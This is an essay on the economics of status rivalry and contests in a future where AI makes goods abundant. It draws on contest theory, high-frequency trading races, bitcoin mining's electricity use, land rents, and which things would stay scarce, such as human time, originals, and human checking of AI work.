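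Benchekroun and Long (2016), in *Status Concern and the Exploitation of Common Pool Renewable Resources*, model companies that fish a shared stock and want either a bigger catch or a bigger profit than their competitors. Rivalry over catches makes all of them fish harder. Rivalry over profits makes them fish less than they would without any concern for status, but only when the stock is within a certain range of sizes. In the long run, both kinds of rivalry leave fewer fish.

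### When machines do the work

In the worked example, people stop making more status goods because they would rather have the free time. If machines do everything, that limit disappears. In Hopkins and Kornienko's formula, *P* is the value of what people give up to compete. Once private consumption has satiated and competing takes no leisure, *P* falls to zero, and people have no reason to hold anything back from the competition. Hopkins and Kornienko exclude this case by assuming that more private consumption is always worth something. In the example, a household whose machines made *M* units would put *M* − 1 of them into status, which is 1 unit when *M* is 2 and 199 units when *M* is 200.

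Other wants may reduce spending on status without capping it. Some wants unrelated to rank, such as funding research or making art, may also have no limit. If such a want has weight *a* and the same logarithmic form as status, which has weight *b*, the household puts *b* / (*a* + *b*) of its surplus into status. Someone who cares three times as much about art as about status spends a quarter of the surplus on status, and that amount grows without limit if the surplus does.

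Guilt can also limit status-seeking. Experimenters often find that people dislike being too far ahead as well as being behind. Hopkins calculates an example with incomes spread evenly between 1 and 2, in which being behind has a weight of 0.5 and being ahead a weight of 0.4. Everyone with an income of 1.6 or more then settles on the same visible consumption, 0.792, and the rich stop trying to outdo one another. But this limit rises in proportion to incomes, so if all incomes rose a hundredfold, it would be 79.2.

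Spending on status can continue even if only some people care about it. Hopkins models a population in which some people ignore status altogether, and finds that those who do care still overspend, even when they are a vanishingly small minority, because they compare themselves with everyone else. Total spending on status is smaller when fewer people care about it, but it could become very large if that minority owned most of the machines.

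Household machines could also build more machines instead of status goods, if their owners preferred a grander display later. *How Status Concerns Can Make Us Rich and Happy* (Strulik, 2013) models an economy in which some people compare their wealth with the average and others do not. In the long run, if the economy can grow, both types are happier when more people are competitive. Rivalry over wealth delays consumption but does not reduce people's demand for resources, since the machines they build also use steel and electricity.

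Physical constraints are the most likely limit on demand from status-seeking. Benchekroun and Long quote the biologist Richard Dawkins on why forest trees are so tall. He explains that a tree shorter than its neighbours would be overshadowed, though all the trees would save resources if the whole canopy were lower. Yet trees do stop growing, because at some height another metre of trunk takes more energy than the extra light provides. Demand for status goods could reach similar limits. A household can sail only so many yachts, and its neighbours can notice only so many, although each yacht could still get bigger. If materials or moorings run short, their prices rise, and more of the spending becomes a transfer to their owners.

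### When concern for standing distorts nothing

In *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure* (2009), Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta challenged the idea that people who compare themselves with others must work and consume too much. They argued that someone who spends more today gains standing today but has less to spend later, and so loses standing later. Forward-looking people weigh the gain against the loss, and the two can cancel exactly.

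Arrow and Dasgupta's basic model has identical households who supply a fixed amount of labour and choose how much to consume and how much to invest. When everyone else consumes a little more, a household loses a fraction *k* of what it would gain from consuming that much more itself. If *k* is below 1 and is the same at every level of consumption, households in a market save and spend exactly as a planner who cared about all of them would choose. Spending does the same proportional harm to others in every year, so moving it from one year to another helps nobody. Arrow and Dasgupta cite American survey estimates in which a rise in everyone's income adds two-thirds as much to a person's well-being as an equal rise in that person's income alone, which would make *k* about a third.

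When households can choose their hours, the result holds only if they compare their leisure with others' too, with the same *k* as for consumption. Arrow and Dasgupta show that households that compare consumption but not leisure work longer, consume more and accumulate more capital than would be best for them. Households that compare leisure more than consumption work too little.

The value of *k* is also unlikely to stay constant as people grow very rich. If their absolute wants satiate, almost everything they gain from further spending comes from being ahead of others, and *k* approaches 1. Households that put off spending until then would be saving for a time when their gains from spending came mostly at others' expense, so competing households would save too much before then. In the worked example, *k* is exactly 1 for status goods. Arrow and Dasgupta exclude that case from their theorem,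 remarking that every feasible path is equally good if only relative consumption matters and everyone consumes the same. With fixed labour, an economy devoted to status goods is therefore no worse for its members than one that makes hardly any, unless they had a better use for the resources.

Even where the cancellation is exact, it means only that households could not all do better by spending differently. Their consumption can still grow every year as the economy expands.

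Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, had already made the argument that best answers Arrow and Dasgupta. He starts from the finding that most people would accept a smaller house if it were bigger than everyone else's, but would not make the same trade with holidays. Such people will give up too much leisure for bigger houses, because each household gains standing from a bigger house and loses little by taking a shorter holiday, but the gains in standing cancel out across the neighbourhood. Frank accepts that this race would not happen if people cared equally about their position in both. So he agrees with Arrow and Dasgupta about the theory, and the surveys showing that people compare houses more than holidays favour his view of the facts.

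Quintana-Domeque and Turino (2013), in *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption*, prove Frank's point by adding a good that other people can't see to Arrow and Dasgupta's model. A household divides its money so that the last pound spent on the visible good brings it as much satisfaction as the last pound spent on the invisible one. It ignores the loss that its visible spending causes others, which a planner would subtract. As a result, households always buy too much of the visible good when labour is fixed. If people choose their hours and can also show off their leisure, Quintana-Domeque and Turino can prove only that households buy too little of the invisible good. Whether people then work too much or too little depends on whether showing off consumption or leisure matters more.

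Showing off leisure could even reduce demand. Veblen's leisure class displayed its wealth partly by visibly doing nothing useful, which uses few resources. But leisure would no longer set anyone apart if machines gave it to everybody.

### The fifteen-hour week

The history of working hours offers a rough check on this argument. When Keynes wrote, the international standard for industry was a 48-hour week, and in most rich countries a full-time week is now about 40 hours. If people have about 80 hours a week for work or leisure, the share they spend working has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would have reduced it to about 0.19.

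With a starting productivity of 2 and a status weight of 0.25, the worked example also gives a 48-hour week. An eightfold rise in productivity, the top of Keynes's range, cuts that to 20 hours. To get 40 hours instead, the status weight must be about 0.94, and starting productivity must be high enough that nearly two-thirds of output in 1930 already went on status goods. That is hard to believe, since many households then lacked indoor plumbing. Such rivalry could explain part of the gap between Keynes's forecast and what happened, but not most of it. The version in which people care about absolute gaps does worse, because it implies that hours rise with productivity beyond a certain point.

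There is more direct evidence that comparison affects how much people work. Frank cites research finding that an American woman was 16 to 25 per cent more likely to look for a paid job if her sister's husband earned more than her own husband. Other work he cites finds that people work longer in countries and periods with greater earnings inequality, which would be consistent with trying to keep up with top earners. He also notes that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median earner's income rose only about 15 per cent. Schools may be part of the reason, since parents who don't keep pace with local spending on housing may have to send their children to below-average schools.

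Several other explanations for the missing leisure do not involve rivalry. People's ordinary wants may still not be satisfied, because inventions since 1930, such as antibiotics and air travel, have added to the things they want for their own sake. Higher pay also means giving up more money for each hour off, which can offset the wish for more leisure. Some people like their work, and many can't find a good job with short hours. Others have taken their leisure as longer schooling, paid holidays and retirement, which a count of weekly hours misses. The gains from growth have also gone disproportionately to the richest. Frank reckons that the top 1 per cent of Americans should have been spending three times as much in the early 2000s as in 1979. If most people's pay barely rose, they had little reason to work fewer hours.

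People may also have kept working because they had got used to each new comfort. Arrow and Dasgupta note that this has been hard to confirm in data on what households buy, and that one American study of food spending found no sign of it.

Differences between countries suggest that institutions also affect how much people work. Employed Americans work roughly 1,800 hours a year and employed Germans roughly 1,350, though both countries are rich and productive. Part-time work, longer holidays and union agreements account for much of the difference, but these may themselves be ways for workers to limit competition with one another, since a worker who takes the same six weeks off as everyone else doesn't fall behind.

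These explanations lead to different expectations about abundance. If hours stayed long because pay stagnated or employers required them, a society that shared AI's output widely might take the leisure Keynes predicted and stop asking for more. If people keep discovering new things to want, demand will grow whether or not they compete. Once machines do most of the work, however, working hours will no longer indicate how much people want. A household could work fifteen hours a week, or not at all, and still run its machines day and night to keep up with the neighbours.

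## How much do rivals spend when only outspending the others wins?

Economists call a competition a contest when each side's chance of winning a prize, or its share of the prize, depends on its spending relative to its rivals', and nobody gets their money back. A household that overspends on a car to keep up with the neighbours still has the car, but the losing side in a lawsuit has nothing to show for its lawyers' fees, and a company that lobbies unsuccessfully for a government contract can't recover what it spent on lobbying.

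The economist Gordon Tullock began this line of research in 1967, using theft as one of his examples. A burglary moves money from the victim to the thief without changing total income. But would-be thieves put time and tools into competing to be the one who succeeds, and Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *Rent Seeking* that society loses these resources before anyone has stolen anything. Competing for a prize therefore uses up resources even when the prize is only a transfer. Rent dissipation is the fraction of the prize's value that the rivals together use up.

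### A contest for a prize of 100

In the model Tullock published in 1980, spending works like buying lottery tickets. If one side spends *e* and all sides together spend *E*, its chance of winning is *e* / *E*. With a prize worth *V*, its expected gain is

(*e* / *E*)*V* − *e*.

One more pound raises the chance of winning by (*E* − *e*) / *E*², so a side keeps spending until

*V*(*E* − *e*) / *E*² = 1.

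If there are *n* identical rivals, each spends *E* / *n*. Putting that in place of *e* gives

*E* = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*.

When the prize is 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in all. As more rivals join, the total approaches 100.

Both rivals would do better if each spent 1. Their odds would still be even, and each could expect to gain 49 instead of 25. But neither can trust the other to hold back, because the best reply to a rival who spends 1 is to spend 9, which wins nine times out of ten and brings an expected gain of 81.

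Economists model how much spending affects the odds in a contest by raising each side's spending to a power *β*, then taking its share of the total as its chance of winning. If *β* is small, spending twice as much as a rival barely improves the odds, and if it is large, a slight lead almost guarantees victory. When *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, they spend *βV*(*n* − 1) / *n* in total, as long as *β* is no greater than *n* / (*n* − 1).

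At the extreme, the highest spender always wins, as in an auction where every bidder pays their bid. No fixed bid is safe, because a rival can top it by a penny. Hillman and Long explain that the only stable strategy is for bidders to choose their bids at random. Two rivals for a prize of 100 would each be equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100, so together they would spend 100 on average, the full value of the prize.

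| How decisive spending is (prize of 100) | Total spent by two rivals | Total spent by ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (*β* = 0.5) | 25 | 45 |
| As in a lottery (*β* = 1) | 50 | 90 |
| The highest spender always wins | 100 on average | 100 on average |

These figures are for rivals who value the prize equally. If one side values it at 100 and the other at 20, total spending falls from 50 to about 17 in the lottery and from 100 to 12 in the auction. Spending is highest between evenly matched rivals because, in an uneven contest, the less eager side bids little or nothing and the other can beat it with a small bid.

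### The prize limits the money, not the machines

In all these versions, rational rivals on average never spend more in total than the prize is worth. If the prize's value stays the same, their total spending does too, however rich they become, so it can grow without end only if the prize does. Some prizes grow with the economy. A monopoly is worth more in a larger market, and in the worked example of status badges, buyers were willing to pay about 200 times as much once they were 100 times as productive.

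A larger prize need not attract proportionally more spending. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, study rivals who divide a prize of size *Z* and value each extra unit less than the one before. If effort costs one unit of money, total spending is

*E* = *Z* · *v*′(*Z* / *n*) · (*n* − 1) / *n*,

where *v*′ is the value of one more unit to somebody who already holds an equal share. If value rises with the square root of the share, a prize 100 times larger draws only ten times as much spending. If it rises roughly with the logarithm, spending levels off. If people satiate, it drops to zero, so a contest over food would end once everyone's share was more than they could eat. Endless growth in spending therefore requires a prize that keeps growing and that people don't tire of.

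This may help explain the Tullock paradox, Tullock's observation that companies often spend little on lobbying for very valuable favours. Hillman and Long discuss two other reasons for the low spending. Politicians in democracies have to hide the favours they grant, which makes it harder to compete for them openly. Lobbying groups also usually seek something that benefits all their members, such as a tariff, so each member is tempted to let the others pay.

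The value of the prize limits how much money rivals spend, but not how much computing power they use. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth £100 million by buying computing power, and each spends £25 million. At £1 per hour of chip time, each buys 25 million hours. If the price falls to 10p, each buys 250 million hours for the same money and still has an even chance of winning.

Whether rivals also use more electricity depends on why computing became cheaper. Suppose they keep spending the same fraction of their money on power. If chips do ten times as many calculations with the same electricity, the rivals' electricity use doesn't change. If electricity becomes ten times cheaper, they use ten times as much. A household with a more efficient boiler burns less gas because it wants a certain amount of warmth, but rivals in a contest have no such target, so they use the saved electricity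 for more computing.

### When rivals spend too much

In an all-pay auction, rivals can together spend more than the prize is worth even if none of them makes a mistake. If two rivals each bid at random between 0 and 100 for a prize worth 100, their combined bids average 100 but exceed it half the time.

People in laboratory contests also spend more on average than the formula predicts. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) reviews experiments that mostly used Tullock's lottery version. In the earliest, from 1989, pairs of participants competed for $8, and each spent $2.24 on average instead of the predicted $2. Across 30 later experiments, median spending was 72 per cent above the prediction, and in some the average participant lost money.

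Some participants simply like to win. Sheremeta had groups of four compete 30 times for a prize of 120, and then once for a prize of zero, after telling them they would still have to pay their bids. More than 40 per cent bid anyway, and those who did tended to bid more for the real prize. Sheremeta also describes a later experiment by Mago and colleagues in which about two-thirds of participants behaved as though they wanted to earn more than the others in their group.

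If each of *n* rivals values winning at *w* on top of the money prize *V*, they spend (*V* + *w*)(*n* − 1) / *n* in total. With a money prize of 100 and *w* = 50, ten rivals spend 135. The prize still limits spending if it includes the pleasure of winning, but an outsider can't see that pleasure, and it could exist even with no money at stake.

Confusion accounts for some of the overspending too. Sheremeta limited bids to 60 in one version of his experiment and to 40 in another. The best bid was 22.5 in both, so neither limit should have mattered, but bids averaged 29.3 under the higher limit and 21.0 under the lower one. People who choose partly at random bid more when the range is wider. Dickson and colleagues suggest that the small size of laboratory prizes is another reason, since in their model a small prize can attract more spending than it is worth. So it is unclear how much of this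 overspending would occur among experienced firms competing for large sums.

### Racing to trade first

In 2010 a company finished a $300 million fibre-optic cable that cut the time a signal took to travel between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Some reports put the price of access at up to $300,000 a month. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, reports that within a few years traders had moved on to microwave towers and lasers.

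The buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second. When the price of a contract on American shares moves in Chicago, the price of a nearly identical fund in New York is briefly out of date. The first trader whose order reaches New York can buy or sell at the old price. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so even if every firm sees the price change at the same instant, only one gets the profit.

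Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), used data on this pair of securities from 2005 to 2011. Over that period, the median time a profitable gap stayed open fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap stayed the same. Each investment in speed made the previous one obsolete, so rivals can keep building new equipment even though the profit they compete for doesn't grow.

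This one trade was worth about $75 million a year. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures all such races using nine weeks of messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages include orders that arrived too late, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute. The winner was typically 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead and made an average profit of about £2. The races accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won 82 per cent of them.

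From these data Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The estimate depends on how soon after the first order a rival's order must arrive to count as part of the race. *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, by the brokerage firm Lime, gives the full range as $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, with an estimate of $6.5 billion for 2020. The prize was larger that year because of heavier trading rather than faster racers.

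These sums are the value of the prize, not what firms spend on cables, chips and engineers to win it. The slightly slower firm won only about 4 per cent of the time, because of random delays inside the exchange's computers, so the contest is close to one in which the highest spender always wins. In theory, similar firms would spend most of the prize on racing, but none of these studies measured whether they do. Some of their spending is also only a transfer, such as the fees that exchanges charge for placing a firm's servers next to their own.

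Other investors pay for the race, because firms that offer to buy and sell shares charge everybody a little more to cover the times when faster rivals trade at an outdated price before the firms can change it. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races, for example by having exchanges process orders in batches, would cut this cost of trading by 17 per cent.

### Mining bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Operators called miners run computers around the world that compete to update its record of payments. About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add the next batch and receives new bitcoins and the users' fees. The winner is the first to find a number that passes a test, and the only way to find one is to guess. A miner's chance of winning is therefore its share of all the guesses, as in Tullock's lottery. When miners add machines, the software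 makes the test harder, so more guessing doesn't produce more bitcoins.

If the theory is right, thousands of miners should together spend nearly the whole reward. At the end of 2024 they were earning about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, worth roughly $15 billion. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2025) estimates that they were using electricity at a rate of 183 terawatt-hours a year, more than many countries use. Assuming they paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity cost about $9 billion a year. Electricity makes up more than 80 per cent of miners' cash costs, according to the Centre, so total cash costs were at most about $11.5 billion. That leaves less than a third of the reward for machines and any profit.

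Bitcoin miners' electricity use has risen even though their chips have become more efficient. Between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, the energy needed for a trillion guesses fell from a little over 60 joules to 23.7. If miners had kept making the same number of guesses, their electricity use would have fallen by about 60 per cent. Instead they made more than five times as many, and their electricity use rose by 111 per cent.

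If the reward had been constant, electricity use should have stayed about the same. Part of the doubling came from a rise of roughly 60 per cent in the reward in dollars, because bitcoin's price more than tripled while the number of new coins halved. The rest is probably because the price had shot up in late 2020 faster than miners could buy machines, so in early 2021 they were still spending much less than the reward justified.

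The halving in April 2024 is a better test. Bitcoin's software cuts the number of new coins by half about every four years, which reduces the prize overnight for reasons unrelated to chips or electricity prices. Estimated electricity use fell from 180 terawatt-hours a year in March to 138 at the end of June. By the end of December it was back to 183, after bitcoin's price had risen by about half. Miners' electricity use followed the prize, but changed proportionally less. Once miners have bought a machine, it is worth running as long as the reward covers the power bill.

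These estimates partly assume what they seem to show. The centre's *Methodology* explains that its index assumes miners use only profitable hardware, so the estimate of electricity use tends to fall whenever mining becomes less profitable. However, the centre's survey of mining companies gives the index some independent support. The machines they reported running in June 2024 implied electricity use of 138.2 terawatt-hours a year, almost the same as the index's 137.4.

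Bitcoin's electricity use was about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to preliminary Cambridge figures. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* measures the increase from June 2024, just after the halving. The increase since December 2024 is about 4 per cent, though the two figures come from different methods and the new survey covers only a little more than half of the network. Electricity use seems to have stayed close to its level before the halving, even as the machines became much more efficient.

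The guessing involved in mining makes it more expensive for an attacker to rewrite the payment record, so mining's defenders argue that the electricity it uses provides security. But a digital currency can secure its records without such a contest. Ethereum replaced mining with another method and now uses 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026), which is less than a twenty-thousandth of what Bitcoin uses.

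### From two computer races to a whole economy

Machines already do nearly all the work in both contests, as they might in an economy run by AI. The wish for free time, which limited the status race in the worked example, therefore has almost no effect here. Instead, the value of the prize limits the spending.

Both prizes are small compared with the world economy. Bitcoin used about 0.54 per cent of the world's electricity in mid-2024. Miners can't profitably spend more than the reward, however many machines they buy. But if AI and robots halved the price of electricity and bitcoin kept its value, miners could buy about twice as much electricity for the same money, and competition would push them to use it.

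In both cases, the prize also comes from outside the contest. The miners' reward depends on what other people will pay for bitcoins, and the traders' profits depend on how much other investors trade. In a whole economy, rivals may fight over what they produce themselves. Amegashie (2024), in *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society*, models people who can gain status by producing more or by competing for a share of what others have produced. Part of everyone's output is safe, and the rest goes into a common pool that people compete for. Because the pool is a fraction of total output, it would be a hundred times bigger if AI made everyone a hundred times more productive.

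People in this model have a limited amount of effort. When they are using all of it, a stronger desire for status makes them put less effort into taking from others if property is very secure, but fight more and produce less if property is insecure and there are many rivals. When they have effort to spare, a stronger desire for status makes them both fight and produce more, however secure property is. Amegashie does not write about AI, but cheap machine labour would presumably leave people with more capacity to spare. Protecting property better doesn't always shrink the pool people fight over, because they may produce so much more that the pool grows even though a smaller fraction of output goes into it.

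However, these two cases probably exaggerate how much of the spending on rivalry would be wasted elsewhere. Mining chips do little except guess numbers, while much of the work people do to get ahead is useful to others, like that of the surgeon who takes on more patients.

Resources can also leave a contest when somebody else will pay more for them. Mining companies own land and power connections that AI companies want, and AI companies, whose own spending may be partly a contest, can often pay more. About 10 per cent of the miners in the new Cambridge survey had already moved some of their power to AI or similar computing, and more than 40 per cent of the others said they were definitely exploring it, according to TheEnergyMag. Conversion is expensive because AI servers need better cooling, faster networks and a more reliable power supply than mining machines. But when other users push up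 the price of electricity, miners can buy less of it with the same reward.

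## What would stay scarce if AI made ordinary goods nearly free?

Rivals in a contest spend more when the prize is worth more, so the competition that remains once goods are abundant depends on which prizes stay valuable. One way to find out is to imagine a machine that copies any object at no cost. In "Business As Usual During Alterations", a 1958 short story from *Astounding Science Fiction*, two such machines appear outside a city hall. The machines can also copy each other, so everyone soon has one, but people keep trading. A grocer expects few customers to want beans when they can have smoked pheasant, so he plans to turn his supermarket into a delicatessen with one item of every fancy food in the world.

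Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, imagine a similar machine to ask whether people would still have jobs. At first only some people own it, and the most popular goods become free while everything else becomes more expensive by comparison. Once everybody owns one, the price of whatever it makes falls to zero. A pair of Prada trainers that sells for €870, largely because of the logo, would then impress nobody. Alfano and Maffettone argue that people who still cared about status would turn to goods that contain other people's time, which the machine can't copy. Copied goods would be worthless as wages, so buyers would have to pay with their own time, or with money that buys someone else's. There would therefore still be jobs and money. They concede that the argument fails if the machine can copy people too.

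Such a machine would leave more than human time scarce. A perfect copy of a Van Gogh is not the canvas he painted, and copying a degree certificate doesn't copy the work its holder did to earn it. The machine also couldn't make a second plot of land in the same location. Real AI systems and robots also need chips and electricity, which the thought experiment treats as free.

### Would the money go to landowners?

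People could use what they save on machine-made goods to bid for land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) works out when they would. In its model, people consume an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and other goods. They start with *M* units of general resources, which they can either use to make the automated good or consume directly as other goods. If one unit of resources makes *A* units of the automated good, each takes *q* = 1/*A* units of resources to make, and *X* of them take *qX*.

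People value land and everything else logarithmically, with weights *β* and *γ*. They therefore divide whatever they don't spend on automated goods between the two in the ratio *β* to *γ*, however rich they are. As a group they consume *M* − *qX* units of everything else, because that is what the machines leave. Total rent, which is the price of land *p* times its fixed quantity *S*, must then be

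*pS* = (*β* / *γ*)(*M* − *qX*).

Suppose *β* = *γ* and *M* = 100. If people put 60 units of resources into automated goods, they consume 40 units of everything else and pay 40 in rent. If automation cuts the 60 to 10, consumption of everything else and rent both rise to 90. Rent is only a transfer, so the 50 units of resources freed all go into everything else, and none go into land. Even if automated goods became free, rent would rise only to 100, unless AI also increased *M* by supplying more of the general resources.

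Rent falls if people respond to cheaper goods by buying so many more that their total spending on them rises. Suppose automated goods become ten times cheaper and people buy twenty times as many. The resources going into these goods double, say from 30 units to 60, and rent drops from 70 to 40. Song therefore defines abundance by what people spend on a good rather than by its price. A good becomes abundant when the resources used to make it, *qX*, shrink towards zero.

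Which way demand goes depends on how quickly people tire of extra goods. If *v*′(*x*) is the value of one more unit to somebody who already has *x*, Song's measure is

*ρ* = −*x* *v*″(*x*) / *v*′(*x*).

When *ρ* is 2, consuming 1 per cent more lowers the value of another unit by about 2 per cent. The table shows what Song's equations give for a simulated economy in which each person starts with 10 units of resources and the machines become 100,000 times more productive.

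| How fast people tire of automated goods | Demand for them | Price of the fixed good, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly (*ρ* = 1.8) | Grows less than productivity | 2.8; 9.9 |
| In between (*ρ* = 1) | Grows in step with productivity | 3.3; 3.3 |
| Slowly (*ρ* = 0.6) | Grows more than productivity | 3.8; 0.05 |

In the bottom row land ends up almost worthless, because people would rather put nearly all their resources into machine-made goods.

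Song leaves status out of the model, noting that it could keep people competing after their direct wants are satisfied. The earlier worked example of status spending suggests how including it would change the results. People who compare their machine-made possessions with the average by ratio behave as though *ρ* were 1, so the resources they put into such goods would never dwindle, and land rent would stay level. Those who care about the absolute gap behave as though *ρ* were 0, and would put ever more resources into display while rent fell. If people compare addresses instead, *β* is in effect larger and rent is higher, but the competition uses no extra resources.

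The model also assumes perfect competition among the makers of automated goods, the same weights for everybody, and a single good in fixed supply. A monopolist could keep prices high however little its goods cost to make. In practice, high rents would encourage building, and cheap robot labour could make towers and fast transport less expensive, bringing more places within reach of the centre. If AI took over most jobs, living near them would matter less. Song's numbers come from simulations, and the paper proposes tests on city data but does not run them. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* gives land a larger role, and suggests that housing could absorb much of even an enormous rise in wealth, as it does in rich countries now. That is plausible if people tire of machine-made goods quickly and planners or geography limit building, but otherwise the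 case for soaring land rents is much weaker.

Who gets the land depends partly on who owned it to begin with. In Song's model, a person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their initial share of it and their share of all other purchasing power. When *β* = *γ*, the weights are equal, so somebody with 1 per cent of the other purchasing power and no land ends up with half of 1 per cent of the land. Sharing land out equally usually makes access more equal. In a simulated economy of 200 people, it roughly halved inequality in access when the landowners were also rich in other ways. But when the landowners were otherwise poor, it created inequality in access, because the two inequalities had previously cancelled out.

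### Why a fixed stock of chips may earn nothing

Like land, computing power is limited at any moment, but Song shows that this isn't enough to earn chip owners a lasting rent. If people want a fixed quantity of automated goods and better software lets each chip do more, chips and other resources together produce more than anyone needs, and an extra chip becomes worth less and less. In Song's simulation, the rent on the fixed stock falls from 64 to practically zero. If chips instead put a hard limit on output and people still want more than that limit allows, the rent rises from 446 to 607 in an economy with 1,000 units of general resources.

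The first result assumes that people want a fixed quantity, but Bitcoin miners spend roughly what the reward justifies and use every improvement in their machines to make more guesses. In Song's version with a fixed stock, chip owners receive a constant fraction of what buyers spend on automated goods. If buyers were rivals who spent the same sum however cheap computing became, the chip owners' rent would not fall. Rivalry could therefore keep computing power scarce even if users with ordinary needs had more of it than they could use.

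### Paying for a human hand

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects people to spend a growing share of their income on what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on who provides them, such as teaching, nursing, live performance and handmade clothes. He points to farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, because people can eat only so much and spent their rising incomes on other things. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices the rest. Richer households already spend relatively more on human services. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment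 and education.

Imas thinks demand for such things will be slow to level off because it depends partly on what other people have. In his experiments with Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random subset of participants could not get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone, and because the exclusion was random, they could not have taken it as a sign of quality.

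In a second experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints described as made with or without AI. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints, but only 21 per cent to AI-made ones. Imas's explanation is that people feel a machine could always make another, whatever the seller promises.

These results are stronger evidence that people pay for exclusivity than that the money will go to human workers. Nearly half the premium remained when AI made the print, and a seller can create that kind of scarcity at no cost by making only one copy. Bids for a print are also weak evidence of how people would divide a much larger income between, say, live music and longer holidays.

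The economist Philip Trammell made a more basic objection in reply to Imas. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers and handiwork since the Dark Ages. People today are, by his estimate, hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of income that goes to human performers is close to zero because technology gave people new things to buy. He argues that using today's billionaires to predict what everyone will want after AI is like using a medieval English lord's budget to predict an ordinary American's. Imas had already conceded in the essay that labour's share of total income may well fall. He claims only that work in which the human element matters can remain a substantial part of the economy. Such work already employs nearly 50 million Americans, if education, care and hospitality all count.

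Trammell's point matters more for resources than for jobs. If inventors keep producing new machine-made goods that people want, spending on automated goods stays high. In Song's model, that spending keeps land rents down. It also sustains demand for energy and materials, even if people are not competing with each other.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people's capacity to check AI's work to become scarce. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) They argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task falls with the cost of computing, while the cost of checking the result depends on human hours, which are limited. A person can judge a picture or a short answer in seconds, but not weeks of work by a system acting on its own. Income should then shift to people and firms that hold reliable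 records, can prove where something came from, or will insure customers against mistakes.

Proof of origin matters for Imas's argument too, because the premium for human work will last only while buyers can tell it from machine work. Alfano and Maffettone mention that the shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt offers embroidered initials to make its machine-made shirts look handmade. They take this as evidence that people prize the human touch, but it also shows how easily a machine can imitate the look of handmade work.

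Checking is scarce for reasons unrelated to status, since a hospital wants a correct diagnosis regardless of what other hospitals have. It may also become less scarce. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. But they also recommend better monitoring tools and training for human checkers, which would increase the supply of checking, whereas no such investment can increase the number of original Van Goghs.

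### Which scarcities use up resources

A rich society could spend most of its money on scarce things and still use few resources, or spend little on them and use many. The table shows where the money would go and what the competition would use up.

| What stays scarce | Who receives the money | What the competition uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Good locations | Landowners | Almost nothing for the plot. Towers, reclaimed land and faster transport, which people build as substitutes, take materials and energy. |
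| Originals and limited editions | Owners and makers | Very little beyond storage, security and proof of authenticity. |
| Other people's attention and handiwork | The people who provide it | Their hours, but few materials. |
| Human checking of AI's work | Checkers and insurers | Skilled hours and the years of training behind them. |
| Computing capacity | Owners of chips and power supplies | Electricity whenever the machines run, and materials if high rents lead owners to build more. |
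| First place | Whoever sells the means of reaching it | Almost nothing if it is a badge for sale, and a great deal if people win it by building the largest thing. |

Human time is unusual because spending more on it can't increase the total, as it can with yachts. An hour of one-to-one attention takes an hour of somebody's day, so if everybody wanted two hours a day, people would on average have to give two hours each. Wealthy people can get more than they give, but only if others get less than they give.

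In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates a want that growth can't satisfy by imagining two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. One has a yacht 200 metres long, the other builds one of 210 metres, and the first must then add 20 metres. Lengthening a yacht by a tenth while keeping its shape makes its volume about a third larger, so the steel and fuel it needs would increase much faster than its length.

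### Abundance without an end to competition

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do in a "solved world", where advanced AI has gone well. He goes beyond a society without poverty or jobs to a "post-instrumental" one, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) writes that Bostrom considers the loss of paid work a fairly superficial problem. The deeper problem is that machines could do even the things people do for themselves. Exercise would be pointless if tiny robots could condition a sleeper's muscles, and so would study if AI could write knowledge directly into the brain.

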